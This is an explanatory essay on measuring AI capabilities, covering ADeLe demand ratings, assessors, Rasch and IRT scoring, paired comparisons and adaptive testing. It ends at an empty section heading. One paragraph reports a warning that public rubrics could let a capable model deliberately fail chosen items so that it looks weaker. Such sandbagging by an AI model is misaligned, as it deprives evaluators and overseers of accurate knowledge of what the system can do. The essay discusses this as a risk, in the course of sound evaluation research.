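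A model's own confidence can be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it, and all of them overestimated their success rate. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence doesn't necessarily lower it. Researchers therefore also check calibration, for example whether a system succeeds on about 70% of the items to which the assessor gives a 70% chance of success.

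An assessor that reads the raw text of an item may predict a failure without showing what caused it. Measurement layouts, developed by Burden and colleagues, are easier to interpret because the researcher writes down in advance how abilities and demands determine success. Bayesian inference then finds the abilities that would best explain one system's results. For addition, a possible layout is

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_D - D_j)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_C - C_j)}}$$

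where $D_j$ and $C_j$ are the numbers of digits and carries, and $\theta_D$ and $\theta_C$ are the system's abilities to cope with each. If those abilities are 8 and 2, the system has an 84% chance of solving a five-digit sum with no carries, but only a 12% chance of solving a four-digit sum with four carries. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, skill with long numbers can't make up for weakness in carrying.

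This method needs results from only one system, so its estimated abilities don't change when other systems are added or removed. But the researcher must choose the right demands and combine them correctly.

### Eighteen ratings for every item

ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the method in the *Nature* paper, extends the idea from a single type of problem to almost any text-based item. Its first version contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations. Each item has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944 (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026).

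The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* website divides its 18 dimensions into three groups. Eleven are abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, covering everyday life and the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two, which the researchers call extraneous, are atypicality and volume. Atypicality measures how unlikely the item is to have already appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, and volume is based on the time a competent person would need. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a blind choice among four options.

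The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the items. For each dimension, the model received the item and a rubric describing six levels of demand, from 0 to 5. It reasoned step by step and then gave a whole-number rating. For example, it gave a 2 for knowledge of formal sciences to a problem about finding the length of an enlarged picture from the original's width and length and the new width. A question about whether there is a polynomial with a certain link to the perfect squares got a 5 for quantitative reasoning. A panel of human raters chose the same levels for both.

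To turn a system's results into an ability profile, the researchers repeat the following steps for each dimension:

1. Sort the items by their level on that dimension, from 1 to 5, and drop any item that has a higher level on another dimension. An item rated 2 for logical reasoning and 4 for chemistry knowledge says little about logical reasoning, because the system may have failed it for lack of chemistry.
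2. Calculate the share of the remaining items that the system solved at each level.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve to these shares, on the assumption that success drops to zero by an imaginary level 20.
4. Take the area under the curve as the system's ability.

If the curve starts near 100% and falls steeply, the area equals the level at which the system has an even chance of success. An ability of 4 therefore means that the system solves about half of the items at level 4, not most of them. For a curve with steepness *s* that reaches 50% at level *m*, the area is

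$$\text{ability} = \int_0^{\infty} \frac{dx}{1+e^{s(x-m)}} = \frac{\ln(1+e^{sm})}{s}$$

With *s* = 2 and *m* = 4, the area is 4.0. With *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, it is 1.9, although the system already fails half of the items at level 1. The researchers prefer the area partly because it cannot be negative, but it overstates the level that weak systems with shallow curves can handle.

The researchers built profiles for 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the project, reports in its article *ADeLe* that performance on knowledge-heavy tasks depended strongly on a model's size and training. Models trained to reason at length had clear gains in logic, abstraction and social inference.

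The ratings also help explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 61.8% of the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, but only 13.3% of the harder half. The easier problems mostly demanded reasoning at around level 3 and the harder ones at around level 4, close to where the model's success rate fell most steeply as demand rose. The Diamond subset of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than the full set mainly because it demands more knowledge.

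In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team compared the demands that 14 benchmarks make with the skills their creators said they would test. For each benchmark, the team counted all the dimensions it either claimed to measure or did measure, and reported the share that were both claimed and measured. The best result was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems, and nine benchmarks scored zero. A benchmark can score low even when its items require the claimed skill, because they may require it at levels too similar to separate strong systems from weak ones.

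### Success on familiar and unfamiliar items

Because explaining a result after the fact is easier than predicting one, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each language model to predict its results, using only the 18 ratings and unguessability as inputs. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees. They tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks missing from the training data.

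For comparison, they had GPT-4o rate the items in other ways. The simplest was a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. They also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational goals into six levels from knowledge to evaluation, and Miller and Tang's six categories of use for language models, such as summarising and retrieving information. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

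| Inputs to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and the difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
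| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

In the supplement, the captions of the tables for the alternative ratings appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks, so the columns here follow the order in the supplement's other tables.

The 18 ratings gave the best predictions in all three tests, but their lead over the single difficulty rating fell from 0.109 on familiar tasks to 0.048 on new benchmarks. The main argument for the method is its use on unfamiliar items, but the crude difficulty rating alone provides most of the same predictive power there. However, a single rating can't show which skill a system lacks.

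Microsoft's article says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This seems to confuse accuracy with AUROC, which the ADeLe Team reports for GPT-4o as 0.882 on familiar tasks and 0.851 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.88 means that the assessor puts 88% of success-failure pairs in the right order, not that it is right about 88% of items.

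The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as an assessor on the text of the items, and it came closer to matching the random forest than the alternative ratings did. One of the paper's secondary authors acknowledges in a forum post, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, that the random forest's AUROC was only marginally better. The difference in calibration was larger. On unfamiliar items, the gap between predicted and actual success rates averaged 2.2 percentage points for the random forest and 7.5 for the Llama assessor, according to the preprint. The random forest trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, while one run of the Llama assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

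Pooling tasks is a reason for caution with all these figures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that when researchers pool results from several tasks, a success may outrank a failure merely because its task was easier. Suppose a system solves 90% of the items in one task and 10% in another of the same size. An assessor that scores every item with its task's average has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't tell which items within either task the system will fail.

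The supplement's main tables report one AUROC per model for the whole collection. On new tasks and benchmarks, the system's average score isn't available to the assessor, so its predictions must come from the ratings. Even so, its AUROC may be high mainly because it separates harder tasks from easier ones. A separate AUROC for each task would show how well it distinguishes items within that task.

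The random forest also doesn't use the ability profile. It learns directly from the ratings which combinations of demands lead a given model to fail. To test the profiles themselves, Zhou and colleagues tried a formula with no training step. It turns the gap between ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ into a probability for each dimension, and then combines these with unguessability, expressed as the chance *g* of a correct guess:

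$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}\right)^{r} + g^{\,r}\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

The value of *r* controls how much a single weakness counts. At *r* = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean, so strengths can make up for a weakness. Lower values give more influence to the dimension where the system falls furthest short. The researchers tried three values, and 0.25 performed best, with an AUROC of 0.757. The probabilities it produced were off by 10.6 percentage points on average.

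This figure is encouraging for such a simple rule, but it is well below the random forest's 0.838 on familiar tasks. It probably also overstates the rule's accuracy, because the profiles came from the same collection of items. The published evidence therefore supports using the ratings as inputs to a trained predictor more strongly than predicting success or failure directly from a profile.

No assessor could reach an AUROC of 1 on these items, because some successes are lucky guesses or memorized leaked answers, and a model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. The programs that graded the replies and rated the items also made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their figures understate what the ratings could predict, but the same problems limited the rival assessors.

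### Can a language model rate demands reliably?

The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against the consensus of a human panel, reached through the Delphi method, in which experts rate separately and then revise their answers in rounds. The comparison covered 900 ratings, 50 for each dimension. Agreement between GPT-4o and the panel averaged 0.86 on the $r_{WG}$ index, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.83 before they reached consensus.

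The index is less demanding than it looks. It compares the variance of the ratings, $s^2$, with the variance of random ones:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(A^2-1)/12}$$

For a scale with *A* = 6 levels, the random variance is 2.92. If two raters always differ by one level, $s^2$ is 0.5 and the index is 0.83. An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with frequent one-level differences, which are large on a scale from 0 to 5. Some disagreements were larger. For example, the panel rated the demand for applied science knowledge at 0 for a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

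The ratings are at least stable. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, agreement with the original ratings was 0.92. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 reduced agreement with the panel only slightly, to 0.83, and the average AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739. A much smaller Llama model agreed less, at 0.74, but still gave an AUROC of 0.714. Predictions thus seem to tolerate a fair amount of error in the ratings, but explanations of why a system failed a particular item may not.

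GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, so it might misjudge the items it couldn't solve. Zhou and colleagues checked whether its disagreements with the panel correlated with its failures. The average correlation across dimensions was −0.06, which they read as little or no association, but the correlations for individual dimensions ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 items per dimension, a correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction would occur by chance roughly once in 20 tests. Five of the 18 were that large, so rating errors may still be linked to failures on some dimensions.

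### Which dimensions, and how far apart are the levels?

The researchers took their list of abilities from earlier work on human, animal and machine intelligence. The prediction results don't show that this list is the right one. Six inputs did nearly as well as 19 on new benchmarks, though the researchers chose those six after seeing which ones were useful across the whole collection. Reducing the set to 11 dimensions by merging related ones gave an AUROC of 0.745, almost the same as the full set. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little, as long as researchers test how well it explains and predicts results.

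Zhou and colleagues keep the finer divisions because they give more detailed explanations. But the most useful input overall was the demand to judge what one does and does not know, which may partly stand in for general difficulty. The second most useful was unguessability, which is unrelated to the skill an item is supposed to test. The ranking also differed between model families, with volume among the ten most useful inputs for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for the DeepSeek ones.

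Some scales also have too few items. The profiles for knowledge of applied sciences use 4,140 items at level 4, while those for verbal expression use 100 items at that level and only one at level 5. Spatial reasoning was the only dimension for which higher ratings did not go with lower success on items where it was the dominant demand. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of suitable items. Until the collection has more of them, a system's spatial score is weak evidence of its spatial ability.

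The levels were meant to mean the same thing on every scale, with each step up cutting the share of the world's population that could solve an item by a factor of about ten. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this against human results from school surveys and reasoning tests. They used language models to estimate how the whole world's population would have done, and calculated the actual factor for each scale.

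| Dimension | Estimated factor per level | Implied factor over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 10 | 1,000 |
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about 1 |

If these estimates are right, a model that scores 4 for comprehension and 3 for attention isn't necessarily better at comprehension by human standards. But the estimates are uncertain. When Romero and colleagues had language models infer a full group's results from those of a subgroup, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 points on an international survey of school mathematics and science. Unequal steps between levels affect the random forest less because it relies mainly on the order of the levels.

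### Systems stronger than the scales

The first version of ADeLe dates from March 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models in its prediction tests, solved 84% of the items. Zhou and colleagues argue that their scales don't saturate as average scores do, because abilities have no upper limit. Anyone can in principle add a level 6, but the top category of the current rubrics is "5 or above", and several scales have few items there, including only 51 for quantitative reasoning.

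If a system solves 95% of the items at every level, its success curve never falls to 50% within the data, so its estimated ability depends heavily on the assumption that success reaches zero at level 20. The profile would still include a score for each dimension, but the scores of two such systems could differ by a level or more because of a few items. For the best systems of late 2026, the existing collection is therefore probably more useful for finding rare failures than for measuring ability.

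Predictions for o1 already show signs of this problem. On new benchmarks, their AUROC was 0.673 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.672 with GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. For predictions of GPT-4o's own results, the figures were 0.802 and 0.733. The ratings may help less with o1 because a strong model's few remaining failures have more to do with ambiguous questions or wrong official answers, which the 18 dimensions don't cover. The choice of inputs may also contribute, since a version with GPT-4o's ratings and only six dimensions reached 0.737 for o1.

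New items would help, and they take fairly little work to rate because the rater doesn't have to solve them. Running each system on the full collection takes more, although the researchers offer a reduced set of 6,179 items that gives similar profiles. Rating agents is a larger task. The forum post lists planning and execution among the abilities missing from the current dimensions, and those matter for systems that carry out long jobs instead of answering single questions.

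Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could also use public rubrics to deceive, by choosing which items a capable model should deliberately fail so that it has the believable profile of a weaker one. A developer can also lower a model's average score by making it fail items at random, but those failures would be easier to spot in item-level records than failures that follow the demand ratings.

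Most of the evidence for ADeLe comes from the people who built it. Romero's team, which found the uneven steps between levels, includes Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. *Scales++* uses ADeLe's ratings to choose small sets of items but does not test whether the ability profiles are right. An independent group could repeat the main experiment by rating benchmarks published after March 2025 and predicting how current models will do on each item before running them.

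## The case for keeping the average, and whether item weights change rankings

Ability estimates and demand profiles both depend on a model of the items, and that model can be wrong. The plain average needs no such model. Anyone who has the list of right and wrong answers can recompute it, and a system's average stays the same when other systems join the leaderboard. An average over a random sample of *n* items also has a simple margin of error. If the system's true success rate is *p*, the standard error is

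$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula for the average doesn't depend on other systems' results, so it works equally well for a new kind of system. Item response theory also provides an argument for the average, because in its simplest model the total score contains all the information the answers can give about ability.

### Why a Rasch ability only rescales the total

In the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is $e^{\theta-b_j}/(1+e^{\theta-b_j})$ and the probability of a wrong one is $1/(1+e^{\theta-b_j})$. One expression covers both cases, with $x_j$ equal to 1 or 0:

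$$\frac{e^{x_j(\theta-b_j)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_j}}$$

Multiplying these over all items gives the probability of a system's whole row of answers. If $S=\sum_j x_j$ is the total score, the product is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta S}\;e^{-\sum_j x_j b_j}}{\prod_j\left(1+e^{\theta-b_j}\right)}$$

The denominator is the same for every pattern of answers to these items, and ability combines with the answers only in the factor $e^{\theta S}$. To find the probability of a particular pattern among all patterns with the same total, divide by the sum over those patterns. The denominator and $e^{\theta S}$ then cancel:

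$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid S)=\frac{e^{-\sum_j x_j b_j}}{\sum_{y:\,\sum_j y_j=S}e^{-\sum_j y_j b_j}}$$

Once the total number of solved items is known, which items were solved gives no further information about ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

The total also fixes the ranking. The most probable ability is the value of $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_j P_j(\theta)=S$$

The left-hand side increases with $\theta$, so a higher total always means a higher ability, and equal totals mean equal abilities. If every system answers the same items, a Rasch ranking therefore matches the ranking by average score.

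Suppose a test has three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a system solves only one of them. Under the model, the solved item is the easiest one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% of the time and the hardest one 9% of the time, whether the system is weak or strong. The system's estimated ability is −0.80 in all three cases. Solving only the hardest item therefore doesn't raise the estimate, though such an unusual pattern may be a reason to check for a faulty item or a leaked answer.

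The rescaling does change the size of the gaps. If all items have difficulty 0, ability is $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, where *p* is the average score. A rise from 50% to 60% then adds 0.41 to ability, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. Whether progress appears to be speeding up may therefore depend on the scale.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, a June 2025 post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Truong, Tu and colleagues compared Rasch ability with average score on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models identically.

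The identical rankings follow from the proof, so they aren't evidence that the Rasch model describes language models well. A table filled in by coin flips would also give matching rankings. Predicting hidden answers is a better test, and the Rasch model did this with an average AUROC of 0.83 across 22 datasets.

### When the total is no longer enough

The proof requires all items to have the same discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the weighted total $\sum_j a_j x_j$ replaces *S*, so two systems can swap places in the ranking. How easily this happens depends on the items that only one of them answers correctly.

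Suppose system K solves 820 of 1,000 items and system L solves 800. They disagree on 50 items, of which K solves 35 and L solves 15. Items that both solve add the same amount to each weighted total, so L overtakes K only if the 15 items that only L solves have, on average, more than about 2.3 times (35/15) the discrimination of the 35 that only K solves. If the split were 26 to 24, L's items would need an average discrimination just over 8% higher. Item weights are therefore most likely to reorder systems whose scores are already close.

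The weights must also be accurate enough to help. In the research paper behind the Stanford post, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted models with one, two and three parameters per item to results from 172 language models. The two- and three-parameter models predicted hidden answers no better than the one-parameter Rasch model, probably because 172 language models were too few to estimate the extra parameters well. With data like these, an evaluator has little reason to prefer a weighted total to a plain one.

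A model of the items is much easier to justify when systems answer different items. Truong and colleagues give the example of hospitals that test language models on their own patient data, which they can't share for privacy reasons. A system of ability 0 would score 73% on items of difficulty −1 and 27% on items of difficulty 1. If two hospitals' items differed this much, comparing average scores could rank the weaker of two systems higher.

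To test this, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions from each dataset and used them to score a language model left out of the difficulty estimates. The ability estimates from the subsets were generally close to the estimate from the full dataset, while the average scores were often far from the full average. This is good evidence for adjusting for difficulty. But the adjustment requires putting the items on a common scale first, which usually means running some of the same systems on both sets. Hospitals that share neither patients nor systems can't do this from their results alone.

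Another experiment in the paper is less convincing. Truong and colleagues used a model's results on 50 questions to predict which of 50 other questions it would answer correctly. The Rasch model had an average AUROC of 0.78, and the average score had 0.5, which they describe as equivalent to random guessing. But the average score assigns every question the same chance of success, so it can't rank the questions for a single model, and its AUROC must be 0.5 even if it ranks the models perfectly.

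The proof also fails if the Rasch model fits badly, for example because systems guess or the test requires several unrelated skills. The average is still the share of items solved, but it may leave out important differences between systems. A more complicated model may capture some of these differences, or it may fit badly too.

### What benchmark rankings can support

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks as a way to rank systems but is much more doubtful about the scores themselves. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept locked away. Researchers instead put them online and competed on the same items for years, which should have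 made the results unreliable.

In an essay based on his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that models kept their rankings when the dataset changed. His main evidence comes from image classification. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *ImageNot* (2024) went further, using noisy web material to build a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

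Absolute scores are less stable than rankings. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Koyejo, a co-author of the Stanford work on IRT, points out in *Compass and certificate* that the order of the models hardly changed, and compares a benchmark to a compass, which shows developers whether they are moving in the right direction. A regulator or a hospital needs something closer to a certificate, because it must know whether a system is good enough, not just whether it is better than another.

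This evidence supports ranking systems by their averages on a common test, but it doesn't show that averages rank systems better than estimated abilities do. If the Rasch model holds, the two rankings are identical. Hardt's examples also don't test whether a ranking with item weights would carry over to a new dataset even better.

Hardt also thinks the evidence from ImageNet applies less well to language models, for three reasons. The first is that developers train these models on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training included more material resembling the test. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This is much harder when a company doesn't allow outsiders to train its model.

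His second reason is that language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and some ways of combining them can make the order of two models depend on a third. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and a leaderboard ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win. A leads B by 60% to 40%. Now add a weaker model C, which loses to both on A's three tasks but beats A and loses to B on the other two. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70% and takes the lead. A plain mean of the task scores avoids this because C's results don't affect A's or B's mean, but it gives tasks with widely spread scores more influence on the order.

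The third problem arises when models become better than the people who grade them. Researchers can use one model to judge another, but model judges are biased, and correcting for that bias statistically requires some human-graded answers. According to Hardt, when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is no more useful than doubling the number of human-graded answers.

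### Comparing two averages item by item

A ranking also needs a margin of error, and item records can make that margin much smaller. Systems K and L, with averages of 82% and 80% on 1,000 items, show how. Someone who has only the averages might treat the two results as independent and combine their standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}}=0.0175$$

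The gap of 0.02 is only 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

But both systems answered the same items, and only the 50 disagreements affect the gap. If K and L were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$ for the difference between K's and L's wins. The paired comparison is therefore

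$$\frac{35-15}{\sqrt{50}}=2.8$$

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. With the unpaired method, an evaluator would need about 6,200 items to reach the same confidence.

Two systems with these averages could disagree on as few as 20 items or as many as 380, so the two-point gap could be as large as 4.5 standard errors or as small as 1.0.

The paired comparison also fits the Rasch model. For any item, the odds that K alone solves it instead of L alone are

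$$\frac{P_K(1-P_L)}{P_L(1-P_K)}=e^{\theta_K-\theta_L}$$

The item's difficulty cancels out, so the difference in ability can be estimated directly from the disagreements. Here the estimate is $\ln(35/15)=0.85$, with a standard error of 0.31. This is consistent with the proof about totals, because the totals determine which system has the higher estimated ability, while the margin of error depends on how many items the systems disagree on.

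Pairing leaves some sources of uncertainty, such as related items and answers that change between runs. But it requires only the table of right and wrong answers, not IRT software, so even someone who reports only averages has a good reason to keep the item records.

### Choosing items during the test

Running a system on thousands of items can be expensive, and many of them are far too easy or too hard to reveal much about it. Song and Flach (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing*, give the example of a student who has just failed a simple question. A much harder one would probably add little. Adaptive testing avoids such questions through the following steps:

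1. Estimate the item parameters from the results of earlier systems.
2. Start with a provisional ability for the new system.
3. Give it the unused item that provides the most information at that ability.
4. Update the ability estimate with the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Fisher information is the usual measure of how much an item helps estimate a system's ability. Each item adds its information, $a_j^2P_j(\theta)[1-P_j(\theta)]$, to the sum in the standard error formula for ability. This term is highest when the system has an even chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, about 45 such items reduce the standard error of ability to 0.3. If the system has a 90% chance of success on each item, the same precision requires about 124 items, and at 99% it requires more than 1,100.

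In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues published *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, an early application of IRT to language benchmarks that was meant to improve leaderboards rather than replace them. They took the systems on the leaderboard of SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, and compared their ranking on one sample of items with their ranking on another. The two rankings agreed more closely when systems were ranked by IRT ability than when they were ranked by accuracy.

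Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, ran a larger test with adaptive item selection. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks. They then evaluated six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training).

To test the rankings, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same skill, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They always calculated the rank on the second benchmark from plain accuracy, so the comparison didn't favour IRT by definition. They also measured how much a model's score fluctuated between successive checkpoints, relative to its overall change during training. Lower values are better in both halves of the table.

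| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Ability from adaptively chosen items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

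Replacing the average score with an ability estimate substantially reduced rank error on small samples, even when items were chosen at random. Most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items adaptively. With 500 random items, the ability estimate fluctuated slightly more than the average did. Adaptive selection also nearly always avoided MMLU questions with known label errors.

By 500 items, the advantage in rank error is only 0.8 places. That may not be a real difference, since the plain average's rank error rose from 15.2 with 50 items to 16.9 with 100, even though more items should lower it. The reduction in fluctuation is larger and more consistent, and it matters to developers who want to know whether a model is still improving.

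Hofmann and colleagues also compared their method with accuracy on the full benchmarks. Ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items had a rank error of 8.3 and a fluctuation of 4.9, while the full average had 9.1 and 23.8. The fluctuation of 23.8 is odd because an average over all the items should be steadier than one over 500 random items, which had a fluctuation of 10.2. This may be because the measure divides by the change between the first and last checkpoints, so a few small movements can produce a very large value if a score ends close to where it began. The result is weak evidence that the full average is noisy.

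For small samples, though, item parameters clearly helped rank these models. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and many of the checkpoints came from early in training, so their abilities varied widely. The experiment doesn't show whether item weights would help rank leading models that are almost equally good more accurately.

### How many items adaptive testing saves

Truong and colleagues found that adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. But they simulated the 200 test takers, drawing their abilities from a normal distribution, and real language models may not follow the Rasch model so closely. The Stanford post adds a test with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Civil Comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave ability estimates much closer than random selection did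 to the estimate from the full dataset.

The best number of items also varies between systems. Hofmann and colleagues set one test to stop when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The test used about 20 items early in a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

An evaluator who needs only a ranking can save more by stopping once the order is clear. Balkır and colleagues calculate the probability that one system is better than its neighbour as

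$$P(\theta_1>\theta_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Testing continues only for pairs whose order is still uncertain. Since a result from either system helps to separate the pair, the program favours the cheaper one. Pairs that it can't separate within the budget count as ties. Compared with an adaptive test of fixed length, this used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less, and 99% of the orderings that met the confidence threshold were correct.

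Adaptive testing gives up some of the average's advantages. Different systems answer different items, so an evaluator can't simply count disagreements, and the ranking depends on accurate item parameters. Frequently used items may also leak, and Song and Flach note that exam boards therefore limit how often an adaptive test uses the same question. Hofmann and colleagues' method starts every test on a given benchmark with the same item.

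The savings also exclude the work of estimating the item parameters. Truong and colleagues reduce this work by training a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text. Across their datasets, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those from the usual method, which requires many systems to answer each new question.

A simpler option is to choose one small subset of items and give it to every system. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported that 100 items could estimate a full benchmark score to within about two percentage points on average. *BayesAME* (2026) addresses the problem that an evaluator who cares more about reliability than cost doesn't know in advance how many items are enough.

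### When the new system is stronger than the old ones

Methods that predict a full score from a few items use data from earlier systems, but evaluators often want to test a system because it is better than its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method had to estimate a new model's average on the full benchmark from its answers to only 50 items.

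In the first experiment, the researchers randomly chose three quarters of the models as the earlier systems and treated the rest as new. In the second, the earlier systems were the weaker half of the models and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for seven of the methods.

| Method | New systems similar to earlier ones | New systems stronger than earlier ones |
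|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Weighted average of representative items | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT combined with representative items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar systems, nearly all the methods beat the plain average of a random sample. Carefully choosing the items mattered little, and a random sample did very well once the researchers used regression to learn how results on those items relate to the full score.

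For stronger systems, the same regression methods were far worse than the plain average. They had been fitted only to systems with lower scores, so they probably pulled the estimates down towards that range. The two IRT methods lost much less accuracy and were only slightly worse than the plain average with 50 items. With 200 items, though, their errors were 3.0 and 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using regression than against using IRT.

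Only the last method in the table reliably improved on the plain average in both experiments. It predicts the new system's result on every item from the earlier systems' results, and then uses the sampled items to correct those predictions. If the sample contains *n* of the *N* items, the estimate is

$$\hat s=\bar s_{\text{sample}}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar p_{\text{rest}}-\bar p_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

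where $\bar s_{\text{sample}}$ is the actual average on the sample and the two $\bar p$ values are the average predictions for the remaining items and the sampled ones. Suppose a system scores 70% on 50 of 1,000 items, and the predictions average 66% for those items and 62% for the rest. The sample seems to have been slightly easy, so the estimate falls to 66.2%.

This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new systems were stronger, but its average advantage was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that testing more random items can be a competitive alternative. They also say that a random sample of twice the size beats every method, even for similar systems. Their averages support this for stronger systems, where the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 items and no method did better than 4.0 with 50. They don't support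 it for similar systems, where the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items and a plain random sample had 3.3 with 100.

The study measured errors in scores, not in rankings. A method that underestimates every strong system by ten points could still rank them correctly. The study also didn't include adaptive testing, so it doesn't directly contradict the results of Hofmann and colleagues, but they acknowledge a similar limit. Items that none of the earlier models solved all have in effect the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test of a much stronger model soon reaches items whose difficulty it can't distinguish. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly, which reduces the savings because it requires running new systems on many items.

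### The Epoch Capabilities Index

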